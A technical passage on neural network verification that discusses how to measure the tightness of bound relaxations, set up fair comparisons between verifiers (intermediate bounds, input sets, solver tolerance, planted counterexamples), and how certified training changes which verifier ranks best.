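*DualApp* describes another neuron-wise criterion, under which a pair of lines is tightest if it preserves the activation's output range. For an unstable ReLU, only a lower slope of 0 does this. That slope gives the exact lower bound on the two-neuron network when the bias is 0.2, but a slope of 1 gives a tighter one when the bias is 1.2. Choosing the best lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem, so no fast neuron-wise rule can be expected to find them every time.

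Area also depends on an arbitrary scale. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function and its CROWN bounds unchanged, but reduces the area by a factor of 100. Dividing each relaxation's area by that of the tightest convex set, which for a ReLU is the triangle, removes this dependence. Researchers in global optimisation use the same baseline, as *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph of a Trilinear Monomial* (2025) describes for products of three variables. In the two-neuron network each triangle has an area of 1.98, so the ratio is 1.8 for CROWN's default lines, 2.0 for the zonotope and 4.4 for the interval rectangle.

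For multi-neuron relaxations, area becomes volume. The convex hull of k neurons' inputs and outputs lies in 2k dimensions, where computing volumes is expensive. Tang, Zheng and Liu (2023), in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, estimate the volume without building the hull and use the estimate to decide which groups are worth relaxing. If P is the polytope that encloses the group's inputs, their two estimates for ReLUs are

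low = (1/(2k)!) × the product of (uᵢ − lᵢ)uᵢ over the group,

high = volume(P) × the product of uᵢ over the group.

The paper uses groups of three neurons, for which the high estimate can be 720 times the low one. It presents the low estimate as a lower limit on the volume, but it isn't always one. For example, two neurons with the same input between −1 and 1 have a flat hull with a volume of 0. The high estimate is correctly 0, but the low one is 1/6. The verifier is still sound, because it uses the estimates only to choose groups, and any choice gives valid constraints.

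The selection rule keeps groups with small volumes. In one worked example, five neurons have ranges from ±½ to ±3, and the rule keeps all four pairs that contain the neuron with the narrowest range but only one that contains the neuron with the widest. The rule therefore favours narrow ranges, whereas a joint constraint is useful when neurons depend strongly on one another. Still, on a residual network for colour images, the rule used 1,100 groups per problem instead of PRIMA's 7,000, and both tools verified 158 of 161 problems. The number of verified problems is the evidence for the measure, since the volumes don't show how much the margin bounds changed.

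Propagation tightness measures how well interval bounds suit a particular network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define it as

τ = (width of the exact output range)/(width of the interval bounds),

so 1 means that interval arithmetic is exact, and values near 0 mean that it is very loose. The exact range is expensive to compute for a ReLU network, so they use the limit for a vanishingly small box. The pattern of active and inactive neurons then stays fixed, and the network is linear. If each Wₖ includes only the rows of active neurons, then for one output

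τ = (sum of the entries of |W_L ⋯ W₁|)/(sum of the entries of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|).

The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

At the centre of the two-neuron network both neurons are active. The exact product is (2, 0), because x₂ cancels, and the interval product is (2, 2), so the local value is τ = 2/4 = 0.5. The true ratio for the full square is 2.4/4.4, or about 0.55. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared the local value with the true ratio on a small digit classifier. The error was at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

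Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change τ, whereas the width of the interval bounds, which earlier work had called tightness, grows in proportion. But τ describes a network, not a choice of verifier, and a high value doesn't imply high certified accuracy. Among colour-image classifiers tested at ε = 2/255, one trained directly on interval bounds had τ = 0.80 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%, while another, trained with interval bounds only as a weak penalty, had τ = 0.03 and a certified accuracy of 62.0%.

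### Exact optima, attacks and samples as references

The gap, the share closed and the width ratios all need a value for the true optimum. Solving a mixed-integer program gives that value, but a solver that hits its time limit gives only an interval containing it. Salman and colleagues allowed the solver an hour per problem. On an adversarially trained digit classifier at ε = 0.1, it could only narrow the true error rate to between 16.25% and 34.37%. The linear program that solves for every intermediate bound reduced the certified error (the share of images not proved robust) from the Wong–Kolter method's 71.34% to 61.59%, so it closed between 18% and 26% of the gap.

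Exact solvers also finish most often on small networks and networks with few unstable neurons, where relaxations tend to be tight. If a study computes gaps only where the solver finished, its average gap will probably understate how loose the methods are where the solver did not finish.

PGD is much cheaper, but its reference is biased. The attack returns the margin at a real input, m_PGD ≥ m*, so

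m_PGD − L = (m* − L) + (m_PGD − m*).

The second term measures the weakness of the attack and doesn't depend on the verifier. It makes every method look looser than it is, and the share of the gap that each method closes look smaller. It can't change which method ranks first on a single instance, because all the methods are compared with the same reference. But it can make comparisons of gaps across networks misleading, since a larger gap may mean a looser verifier or a network that is harder to attack.

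The two-neuron network shows how large the bias can be. Both ReLUs output 0 on a triangle that covers 16% of the input square, so the gradient there is zero. An attack to maximise y can't move if it starts in the triangle, and returns a maximum of 0. If we treat that value as the true maximum, the joint relaxation appears to close only 45% of the gap from the interval bound, although its bound is exact. An attack that starts anywhere else reaches 2.4, so several random starts would almost always fix the problem here.

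Real classifiers show the same effect. On a digit classifier trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, the PGD error at ε = 0.3, which includes images misclassified without an attack, was 57.29%, and the exact error was 59.85%. The Wong–Kolter method gave a certified error of 66.85%, and the linear program lowered it to 60.17%, closing 95% of the gap to the exact error but only 70% of the gap to the PGD error.

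Stronger attacks reduce the bias but don't remove it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a way to train networks around counterexamples chosen in advance, and counts a counterexample as hidden only if strong attacks fail to find it. Of its 26 models, 22 have at least seven hidden counterexamples, which tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. The true margin on such an instance may be only slightly negative, so a verifier that returns a slightly negative bound is nearly exact, but a study that relies on the attack would count this as a failure to verify a robust input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which includes a benchmark of this type, reports that existing benchmarks usually have no known answer for their hard instances.

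Random sampling is an even weaker reference. Fingerhut and colleagues estimate the true output range from samples, which works for a function of one input. Sampling fails in high dimensions because random points almost never come near the extremes. For example, a network that adds up 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has outputs from −784 to 784, but a million uniform samples would typically reach only about ±80. An exact bound would then appear about ten times too wide. PGD finds the true extreme of this function easily, since the gradient points to the right corner.

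### Averages over many instances

A mean can depend almost entirely on a few very loose instances. Suppose method A has a gap of 0.1 on nine instances and 100 on a tenth, while method B has gaps of 0.5 and 50. A is five times tighter on nine of the ten instances, and probably neither method can verify the tenth. But the mean gap is 10.1 for A and 5.5 for B, which makes B look almost twice as tight. Such outliers do occur, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a loosening of more than 700 on a six-layer network. If that happened on a single instance, it would add more than 7 to a mean over 100 instances.

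The median gap is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, which correctly describes the typical case. But a median can stay low even if a method fails badly on 40% of the instances. Quartiles or a plot of the whole distribution would show these failures.

The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the network with the largest scores dominates any mean of raw bounds across networks. Dividing every instance by its own reference before averaging prevents this. Averaging over rival classes can also mislead. A digit image has nine margins, and the lowest bound decides whether the image is certified, so a method that tightens only the eight easier margins raises the mean bound without certifying anything new. Even a large gain on the deciding margin may not certify the input. The SDP, for example, raised the bound on 2.5 − y from −1.9 to −0.26, which is still below zero.

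Averages of certified radii have a similar weakness. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) examine a randomised method whose guarantees hold with high probability. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the average is extremely sensitive to gains on easy inputs. They reached the best average radius on a standard colour-image benchmark partly by discarding hard training samples and concentrating on easy ones. The trivial classifier is not a concern when two verifiers are run on the same fixed network, but easy inputs still have a disproportionate effect on the average, because images far from any decision boundary have the largest radii.

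A comparison also needs a rule for handling failed runs. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues leave a network out of their box plots when the solver reached only a local optimum, which isn't a sound bound. They report the share of networks that remain, so readers can account for the omission. It is simpler to give each failed run the bound from interval arithmetic, since a user would still have that bound.

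### Four measures to report together

Every comparison should include certified accuracy, since that is the result users care about. Ideally, it should report this at several radii fixed before the experiment, so that a single convenient choice doesn't decide the ranking. It should also report accuracy under a strong attack, which is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier could certify.

The paired difference in L, computed for each image on the rival with the lowest bound, shows improvements that don't change a verdict. A study should report its median and quartiles, along with the share of images on which each method is tighter. This measure doesn't need a reference value because both methods bound the same margin on the same network. When the rival with the lowest bound differs between the methods, the study can compare their lowest bounds directly.

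The one-sided ratio measures how much looseness is left, which a paired difference can't. It should use exact optima on a subset of instances small enough to solve, and the report should give the number of instances on which the solver finished. If only an attack is available, the ratio can overstate the verifier's looseness, because m_PGD ≥ m* and using m_PGD in place of m* can make the denominator too small.

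When two methods compute their own intermediate bounds, the number of unstable neurons in each helps explain why one is tighter. If the counts differ, at least part of the gain probably comes from better intermediate bounds, and the final relaxation may account for less of it. Areas and volumes are better suited to designing relaxations, where a quick estimate is valuable and a later test of the margin bound can correct it.

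## What to hold fixed in a fair comparison

Two verifiers that use the same relaxation can still report different results, because several other settings change the bound. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, report that researchers have no agreed evaluation protocol and claim state-of-the-art performance for several methods without comparing them directly.

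### Intermediate bounds

The source of the intermediate bounds is often the largest hidden difference between verifiers. Salman and colleagues measured the mean certified radius over ten images on a normally trained digit classifier with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons. The radius was 0.0126 with the Wong–Kolter method, 0.0133 with a linear program that reuses the Wong–Kolter intermediate bounds, and 0.0168 with a linear program that solves for its own. Both linear programs use the triangle relaxation, so the 27% gain between them comes entirely from the intermediate bounds. If a table listed only the first and last radii, readers would attribute the whole improvement to the linear program.

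Wang and colleagues compared their branch-and-bound verifier with PRIMA on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. Theirs certified 69.9% of the images, and PRIMA certified 51.0%. But according to a note to the table, their verifier also used up to 80% of its time budget to solve mixed-integer programs for some of the intermediate bounds. The 19-point difference therefore combines the effects of intermediate bounds, relaxation and branching.

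To separate these effects, an experimenter can give every method the same saved intermediate bounds, then repeat the test with each method's own bounds. α-CROWN needs both runs because tightening the intermediate bounds is part of the method.

### Margins, input sets and network files

Bounding each class score separately can give a loose margin bound even when the relaxation is tight. If the rival's score is the output y = r₁ + r₂ of the two-neuron network and the correct class's score is y + 1, the margin is always 1. Even with exact ranges, the correct score is at least 1 and the rival's is at most 2.4, so subtracting the separate bounds gives a lower bound of −1.4. This makes the method look far too loose in a results table. Computing the margin in the last layer of the network file prevents the error, because every tool then bounds the same single output.

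The norm should be fixed along with the radius ε, because the two together define the input set. Around an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the ℓ∞ box lie at an ℓ2 distance of 28ε from the centre, so the ℓ2 ball of radius ε is a much smaller set. For the box, CROWN subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For the ball, it subtracts ε times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 28 times smaller if all the coefficients are equal. A tool that encloses the ball in the box will therefore look much looser than one that handles the ball directly.

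Clipping to valid pixel values should also be the same for every tool. At ε = 0.1, a black pixel ranges over [0, 0.1] with clipping and [−0.1, 0.1] without it. A tool that doesn't clip will certify fewer images, and its attack may return counterexamples that aren't valid images.

Normalization can cause an error in the other direction. Many networks take pixel values after the mean is subtracted and the result is divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 in pixel units becomes about 0.125 in normalized units. A script that passes 8/255 without converting it verifies a box four times too narrow, so its certified accuracy will be too high. It may exceed the accuracy under an attack run in pixel units, which is impossible if both use the same box. Printing each tool's lower and upper input limits in pixel units exposes all of these mistakes.

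Simplifying the network first can change the bound as well. Merging two consecutive affine steps, for example, can tighten interval bounds because weights of opposite sign then cancel. Relusplitter, a tool described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, does the reverse. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify by making stable neurons unstable. To see how this can happen, take a ReLU whose input z stays between 1 and 3, so that its output is always z. The expression

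max(z − 2, 0) − max(2 − z, 0) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the expression to take any value from 1.5 to 2.5.

If two papers report different results for the same method and network, one of them may have simplified the network first. Every tool should receive the same simplified file, and the experimenter should check on random inputs that the simplified network's outputs match the original's.

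### Gradient steps and neuron groups

α-CROWN can be run with many different settings. On the two-neuron network, three gradient steps of size 0.5 reached the exact lower bound, but with steps of size 0.05 it would take 25. After only one step of size 0.5, its bound would be looser than the zonotope's. Wang and colleagues also make the neurons in a layer share slopes when they tune intermediate bounds, which saves memory but can give looser bounds than separate slopes.

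An unfinished run makes the tuned method look weak, sometimes no better than plain CROWN. A plot of the bound against the number of steps shows whether the bound has levelled off. A quicker test is to double the number of steps and see whether the ranking of methods changes. If it does, the original ranking was not settled. The tool should return the best bound from any step, including the CROWN bound it started from.

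Multi-neuron methods depend in the same way on which neurons they group. On the two-neuron network, a verifier that never groups r₁ with r₂ is no tighter than the triangle relaxation. A comparison with equal numbers of groups can still be unfair, because one selection rule may choose more useful groups than another. It is better to fix the time budget and report the group size, the number of groups and the selection rule. Adding groups to an existing set can't loosen the exact optimum, so a bound that gets worse suggests that the solver ran out of time or had numerical trouble.

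### Solver tolerance and rounding

A solver that stops before reaching the optimum can report an invalid bound. Suppose a solver maximises y over the triangle relaxation of the two-neuron network and stops at x = (0, 0). Each z is 0.2 there, and the relaxation allows each r to be as large as 1.1, so the solver reports 2.2. The relaxation's maximum is 3.3, and the network itself reaches 2.4. For a margin of 2.3 − y, the reported lower bound would be 0.1 although the true minimum is −0.1, so the tool would certify a false property.

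The dual problem avoids this error because any valid multipliers give a sound bound. For this network, stopping at μ = 0.5 gives a bound of 3.4, which is valid but looser than the 3.3 given by the best value, μ = 0.55. Salman and colleagues recommend solving the dual when the relaxation isn't piecewise linear, partly because the solver can stop at any time.

Solvers usually satisfy the dual's conditions only up to a tolerance, but a short calculation turns their multipliers into a valid bound. Write the linear program as minimising c·v subject to Av ≥ b, with each equation written as two inequalities and each variable vⱼ between known limits pⱼ and qⱼ. Replace any negative multiplier with 0 and call the result λ. Then

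c·v ≥ λ·b + Σⱼ min(sⱼpⱼ, sⱼqⱼ), with s = c − Aᵀλ.

This holds because c·v = λ·(Av) + s·v. The first term is at least λ·b, and the sum is the smallest value of s·v within the limits.

An SDP needs a different correction. Its dual solution includes a matrix that should be positive semidefinite, but the solver may return one whose smallest eigenvalue is slightly negative, −δ. Correcting for this loosens the bound by δ times the largest possible sum of the diagonal entries of P. In the two-neuron SDP, this sum is at most 1 + 1 + 1 + 4.88 = 7.88, because the ReLU equation keeps the average of each r² at or below the average of z². With δ = 0.001, a reported bound of 2.762 becomes 2.770.

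Rounding can also make a verifier's bound unreliable. Single precision (32-bit arithmetic) keeps about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Near 10,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a verifier subtracts two numbers of that size and gets a margin bound of 0.001, the bound proves nothing, because rounding alone could have produced it.

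In a results table, false proofs of this kind look like a few extra certified images. Recomputing the smallest positive bounds in 64-bit arithmetic can expose these false proofs. It reduces the rounding error but doesn't guarantee soundness. Some tools guarantee it by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their verifier, which is based on zonotopes, is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs.

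Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers are wrong to bound the full-precision model, because the deployed network rounds and its results depend on the order of operations. Verifying the deployed code would address this, but software verifiers don't scale well to large networks, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). To rank relaxations, it is enough for every tool to bound the same real-valued network, but a safety claim about a deployed system must also allow for that system's rounding.

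### Copied baselines and selected images

Rerunning an old method can take too much computing time. Wang and colleagues copied the results of the semidefinite solver SDP-FO because verifying 200 images with it would have taken about 5,400 GPU-hours. Copied accuracies are comparable if the weights, images and input sets are the same. For one network, Wang and colleagues couldn't use PRIMA's published figure because the input normalization differed, so they got a new one from the PRIMA team. Copied running times also depend on the hardware. They note that PRIMA ran on one GPU and 20 CPUs, while their own method used one GPU and one CPU.

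A mismatch in weights, images or preprocessing may look like an ordinary difference between methods. To check for one, the experimenter can try to reproduce the older paper's accuracy on unperturbed images and under attack. If either accuracy differs, there is probably a mismatch. Rerunning the baseline on even a dozen images is a stronger check, because the experimenter can then compare individual bounds.

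Tuning and the choice of images also favour some methods. König and colleagues note that competition developers can adapt their tools' settings to the benchmarks beforehand, whereas an ordinary user often runs a tool with its default settings. A new method tuned for each network therefore shouldn't be compared with a baseline on default settings. For a 100-class image benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so CROWN's score on the remaining images is weak evidence of how it performs on a random sample.

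### Checking results against proved orderings

A method that provably dominates another must never perform worse than it. Salman and colleagues used this as a sanity check on 11 combinations of digit classifier and radius. The linear program that solves for every intermediate bound had a lower certified error than the Wong–Kolter method in all 11.

Another of their results reverses the expected order. On an untrained colour-image network, the mean certified radius was 0.00893 for Wong–Kolter but 0.00852 for the linear program with the same intermediate bounds, even though the linear program can't be looser. The likely cause is the coarse search for the linear program's radius, since the 4.6% shortfall is within the search's 5% tolerance. Starting that search at the Wong–Kolter radius, where the linear program is guaranteed to succeed, would fix the problem.

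A similar anomaly in Wang and colleagues' results is harder to explain. On one colour-image classifier, SDP-FO certified 40.0% of the images and CROWN certified 41.5%. The SDP-FO figure was copied from the older paper, which may have used different images. If the images were the same, and the SDP included the triangle constraints and used the same intermediate bounds, SDP-FO should have done at least as well as CROWN, so its solver probably hadn't converged, which Wang and colleagues say sometimes happens.

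The check works best on individual margins, because averages can hide violations. When a violation appears, the experimenter should first compare the two methods' intermediate bounds, then run the optimization for longer. If the violation remains, the cause is probably a bug, which small networks with known answers can help find. For example, a triangle linear program should return 0 and 3.3 on the two-neuron network.

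Real inputs provide a second check, since no sound lower bound can exceed the margin at any input in the set. Likewise, every hidden neuron's input must stay between its intermediate bounds. ACT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, looks for bugs by comparing its bounds with the values from sampled inputs. The comparison can find an error even when the final bound is too loose to produce a false proof.

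### Planted counterexamples

Attacks and samples can miss the input that would show a proof is false. *SoundnessBench* includes networks with planted counterexamples, so that false proofs can be detected. To plant one, the developers choose a random point near the edge of an input box and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to classify correctly the points that recent attacks have found. Of 260 planted points, 206 survived the final attacks, which included one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps.

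The test found false proofs by three tools. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both falsely verified all nine planted instances when they branched on neurons. Both relied on the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have revealed the bug, because both made the same mistake. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, falsely verified 19 of 20 planted instances on two vision transformers. It had previously reported verifying 100% of a transformer benchmark in that year's competition, a result that later proved unsound.

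Passing the test is weak evidence on its own, because a verifier that always returned "unknown" would pass. *SoundnessBench* includes ordinary instances without planted counterexamples so that nobody can assume every property is false. These instances can also be used to measure how much each verifier can prove. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), however, every instance in this benchmark had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

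Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas can be satisfied, which makes the corresponding properties false, and half can't. The false properties test soundness and the true ones test tightness.

### How far a counterexample may miss

Numerical tolerance can also make a valid proof appear wrong. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, including the input bounds. For example, the property y < 2.4001 holds for the two-neuron network because y never exceeds 2.4 in the input square. But at x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, just outside the square, y is 2.4002. With a tolerance on the input, the judges could have accepted both a proof of the property and this point as a counterexample.

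The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of the reference software. If the output also meets its constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used to penalise another tool.

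For the property y < 2.40005, the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.4, which is 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that returned this input as a counterexample would get full points even though the property is true, and a tool that proved the property would not lose any. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference software also rounds. Researchers running their own comparisons can use the same rule, but should count these near misses separately from exact counterexamples.

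### Checklist for a comparison

1. Give every tool the same network file with the margin as its only output, and confirm on random inputs that any simplified version matches the original.
2. State the norm, the radius, the clipping and the normalization, and compare the tools' input limits in pixel units.
3. Use the same images for every method, and report any filter applied to them.
4. Run the methods from one shared set of intermediate bounds, then again from their own.
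5. Report the number of gradient steps, the step size and any sharing of slopes, and check that doubling the steps leaves the ranking unchanged.
6. Report the size, number and selection rule of neuron groups.
7. Compute bounds from dual solutions, correct them for solver tolerance, and recheck small positive bounds in 64-bit arithmetic.
8. Rerun baselines with comparable tuning where possible, and mark copied results along with their hardware.
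9. Check every proved ordering margin by margin, and investigate each violation.
10. Test each verifier on planted counterexamples, and check its final and intermediate bounds against real inputs.

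## How the way a network was trained changes the ranking

A comparison can follow that whole checklist and still depend on which networks it uses. The same verifiers can rank in opposite orders on two classifiers trained with different methods, even when the architecture, images and radius are identical.

### Why training against a bound makes it tight

Training adjusts the weights by gradient steps that lower a loss, which is small when the margins are large. Standard training computes the loss at the unperturbed images. Adversarial training first runs PGD and computes the loss at the perturbed images PGD finds, so this loss may underestimate the worst case. Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins, so its loss is never below the true worst case.

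A verifier's bound L equals the true minimum m* minus the gap G. Training a network to increase L can therefore raise m*, which makes the network more robust, or shrink G, which makes that verifier tighter on that network. Standard and adversarial training don't involve G.

The two-neuron network shows how G shrinks if the weight on x₂ becomes adjustable:

z₁ = x₁ + wx₂ + 0.2, z₂ = x₁ − wx₂ + 0.2.

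At w = 1 this is the original network. Suppose the margin is 3 − y, so that training has to keep the maximum of y low. The true maximum is 2.4 for every w from 0 to 1.2, but the upper bounds on y are

2.4 + 2w for interval arithmetic,

(1.2 + w)(2 + w)/(1 + w) for the zonotope, CROWN and the triangle program.

Gradient steps on the true maximum would not change w. Steps on the interval bound lower w until it reaches 0, where the bound is exact. The linear bounds also fall as w shrinks, but only about half as steeply as the interval bound at w = 1. At w = 0, x₂ no longer affects the network's output, though the network may need it to tell the classes apart.

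Linear relaxations also become exact if w stays at 1 and the bias rises to 2, because both neurons are then stable and y equals 2x₁ + 4. Interval arithmetic remains loose because it doesn't account for the cancellation of x₂.

| Network | True range of y | Interval | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, bias 0.2 (original) | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 4.4 | −1.6 to 3.3 |
| w = 0, bias 0.2 | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 2.4 | −1.6 to 2.4 |
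| w = 1, bias 2 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 6 |

Interval training makes a network more like the one in the second row, and training on linear bounds makes it more like the one in the third. Interval bounds are exact for the second-row network, but CROWN's are not, because both neurons are still unstable and CROWN's default lower slope of 1 is a poor choice for bounding the minimum.

### The same certificates on three networks

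Raghunathan and colleagues tested their SDP on three digit classifiers trained with other procedures. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on a bound on the network's gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's linear-programming method. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was adversarially trained with 40 PGD steps at a radius of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each verifier failed to certify at ε = 0.1, along with the error under a PGD attack, which is a lower limit on that percentage.

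| Method | Gradient-penalty network | Linear-program network | PGD network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Triangle linear program | 97 | 22 | 100 |
| Gradient bound | 35 | 93 | not applicable |
| PGD attack | 15 | 18 | 9 |

The linear program and the gradient bound each do tolerably well on the network trained for them and fail on the other. The two networks have the same architecture, but the SDP's advantage over the linear program is 77 points on the network trained for the gradient bound and 2 points on the one trained for the linear program. Someone who tested only the second network might reasonably conclude that the SDP wasn't worth the extra time, about 25 minutes per image compared with 5 for the linear program.

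Most of this difference comes from neuron stability. On a typical input, 75% of the hidden neurons in the gradient-penalty network could switch between on and off within the box, compared with 20% in the linear-program network, so the triangle program had far fewer neurons to relax in the linear-program network. Intermediate bounds don't contribute to the difference, because both networks have a single hidden layer.

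The 100% on the PGD network is weaker evidence. Both programs took their intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, which gets loose quickly after the first layer, so a linear program that solved for its own bounds would probably have certified some inputs. That network is also deeper than the other two, so the last column differs in architecture as well as training.

### Networks on which intervals beat CROWN

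The usual ranking holds up well on networks trained without any bound. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on eight image classifiers, four from standard training and four from PGD training. They computed the fraction of test images each relaxation certified at 100 radii and measured the area under the resulting curve. CROWN had the largest area on all eight networks, DeepZ was always second and intervals were always last. On a convolutional digit classifier with standard training, CROWN certified 48% of images and intervals certified 10%, averaged over radii up to 0.07.

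The two methods in the middle of the ranking, CROWN with interval intermediate bounds and hBox, changed places depending on the network. hBox tracks linear dependence through stable neurons but falls back on 0 ≤ r ≤ u at every unstable one. It ranked above CROWN on three networks and below it on five.

Interval training reverses the ranking of CROWN and intervals, so that intervals certify more images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained four-layer convolutional networks on interval bounds. On digits at ε = 0.1, intervals failed to certify 5.8% of images, CROWN 7.1% and the Wong–Kolter method 8.9%. At ε = 0.3 the shares were 10.7%, 65.3% and 97.8%. The order was the same on colour images, where the share certified was higher with intervals than with CROWN by 2 points at ε = 2/255 and 9 points at 8/255.

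CROWN was looser than intervals on such networks because of its default slopes, as in the second row of the table for the adjustable network. Linear relaxations as a class aren't looser there, since CROWN with every lower slope set to 0 would have certified at least the images that intervals did. α-CROWN could recover by tuning the slopes, if it had enough steps.

Jovanović and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected digit classifier in six ways and certified each version with all five relaxations at ε = 0.3. Their published table swaps the CROWN and DeepZ column headings, as a check against the paper's main results shows. With the headings corrected, the percentages of images certified are as follows.

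| Trained on | Interval | hBox | DeepZ | CROWN | CROWN with interval intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 74.0 | 74.0 | 3.7 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 57.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DeepZ | 0 | 0.1 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 1.8 |
| CROWN | 0 | 0 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 0 |
| CROWN with interval intermediate bounds | 1.8 | 10.4 | 37.4 | 56.8 | 70.5 |
| Previous row's bounds, then intervals | 77.9 | 77.9 | 8.6 | 29.0 | 72.6 |

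In every row, the best certifier is the one whose bound was used in training (in the last row, at the end of training). Interval arithmetic certifies 74% of the images on one network and none on another that differs only in its training.

In the fifth row, CROWN with interval intermediate bounds certifies 70.5% of the images, while full CROWN certifies only 56.8%, even though it takes far more computation. Intervals may be tighter than CROWN for that network's hidden neurons, or the different intermediate bounds may have led the area rule to choose worse slopes. Either way, a tool that kept the tighter of the two bounds for every hidden neuron and then tuned its slopes would avoid the loss.

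### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that training with a tighter relaxation often gives worse certified results, which they call the paradox of certified training. They used the same relaxation for training and certification on four image datasets. For a convolutional digit classifier at ε = 0.3, the certified shares were 86.8% with intervals, 83.7% with hBox, 75.4% with CROWN on interval intermediate bounds, 70.2% with CROWN and 69.8% with DeepZ. This ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the tightness order on the standard network.

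They also prove that a perfect optimiser would never show the paradox when one relaxation is provably at least as tight as the other. On the weights where the looser relaxation certifies the most images, the tighter one certifies at least as many, so its own best weights can't be worse. hBox is never looser than intervals but did worse after training, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights.

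The researchers blame two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights. One is discontinuity. Take a ReLU neuron with input z = x + w, where x is between −1 and 1. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches the slope of its lower bound from 0 to 1, and the lower bound on the output drops from 0 to about −1. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump. hBox has a similar jump where a neuron becomes stable. Interval and DeepZ bounds are always continuous.

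The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. In the adjustable two-neuron network, the interval bound 2.4 + 2w is a straight line, and the linear relaxations give a ratio of two polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and work out the degree of the polynomials in δ that the final bound can contain. The degree is 1 for intervals and hBox. For CROWN and DeepZ it can reach

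2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the layer width and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With four hidden layers of 400 neurons that is over a trillion. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a polynomial of high degree can still be nearly flat, but such functions tend to have many local optima where gradient steps get stuck.

A controlled experiment supports the explanation better than the ranking does. The researchers loosened interval bounds by widening each interval by ω at both ends before every ReLU. With four random seeds per setting, the mean certified share fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 73.4% at ω = 2 and 13.4% at ω = 5, so tightness does help when nothing else changes. A second version widened the intervals by at most ω, so it was never looser than the first, but the amount of widening jumped in a sawtooth pattern as the bounds changed. At ω = 2, the certified share was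 78.3% with few jumps, 24.9% with 300 times as many, and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is what a classifier that always answers "one" would score.

The paradox was weak or absent in some cases. On the fully connected digit classifier, the 74.0% for interval training was the best of ten seeds. Their mean was 70.7%, hardly better than the 70.5% from a single run of CROWN with interval intermediate bounds. The same CROWN method narrowly beat intervals on a fully connected classifier of clothing images (41.1% against 40.4%). At the smaller radius of 0.1, training the fully connected digit classifier with DeepZ gave 92.5% and with CROWN 91.6%, against 89.5% with intervals. All the networks were small, and CROWN training ran out of memory on the largest, a four-layer convolutional network.

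Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Wong–Kolter bounds while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The size of the weights in the second layer stayed level until about ε = 0.2, then began to fall around the time that the certified error started to climb. They suspect that training on linear bounds restrains the weights so much that the network loses capacity.

Their remedy, CROWN-IBP, is the method behind the last row of the cross-comparison. It trains on a weighted average of the interval bound and the bound from CROWN with interval intermediate bounds,

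(1 − β) × interval bound + β × CROWN bound.

An average of two lower bounds is itself a lower bound, so the loss stays valid. The weight on the tighter bound, β, usually falls from 1 to 0 during training. This provides tight bounds early, when interval bounds are so loose that training can diverge, and a simple loss later. On MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, this reduced the certified error to 7.02%, from 8.55% for the best earlier interval result.

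### What interval training costs in accuracy

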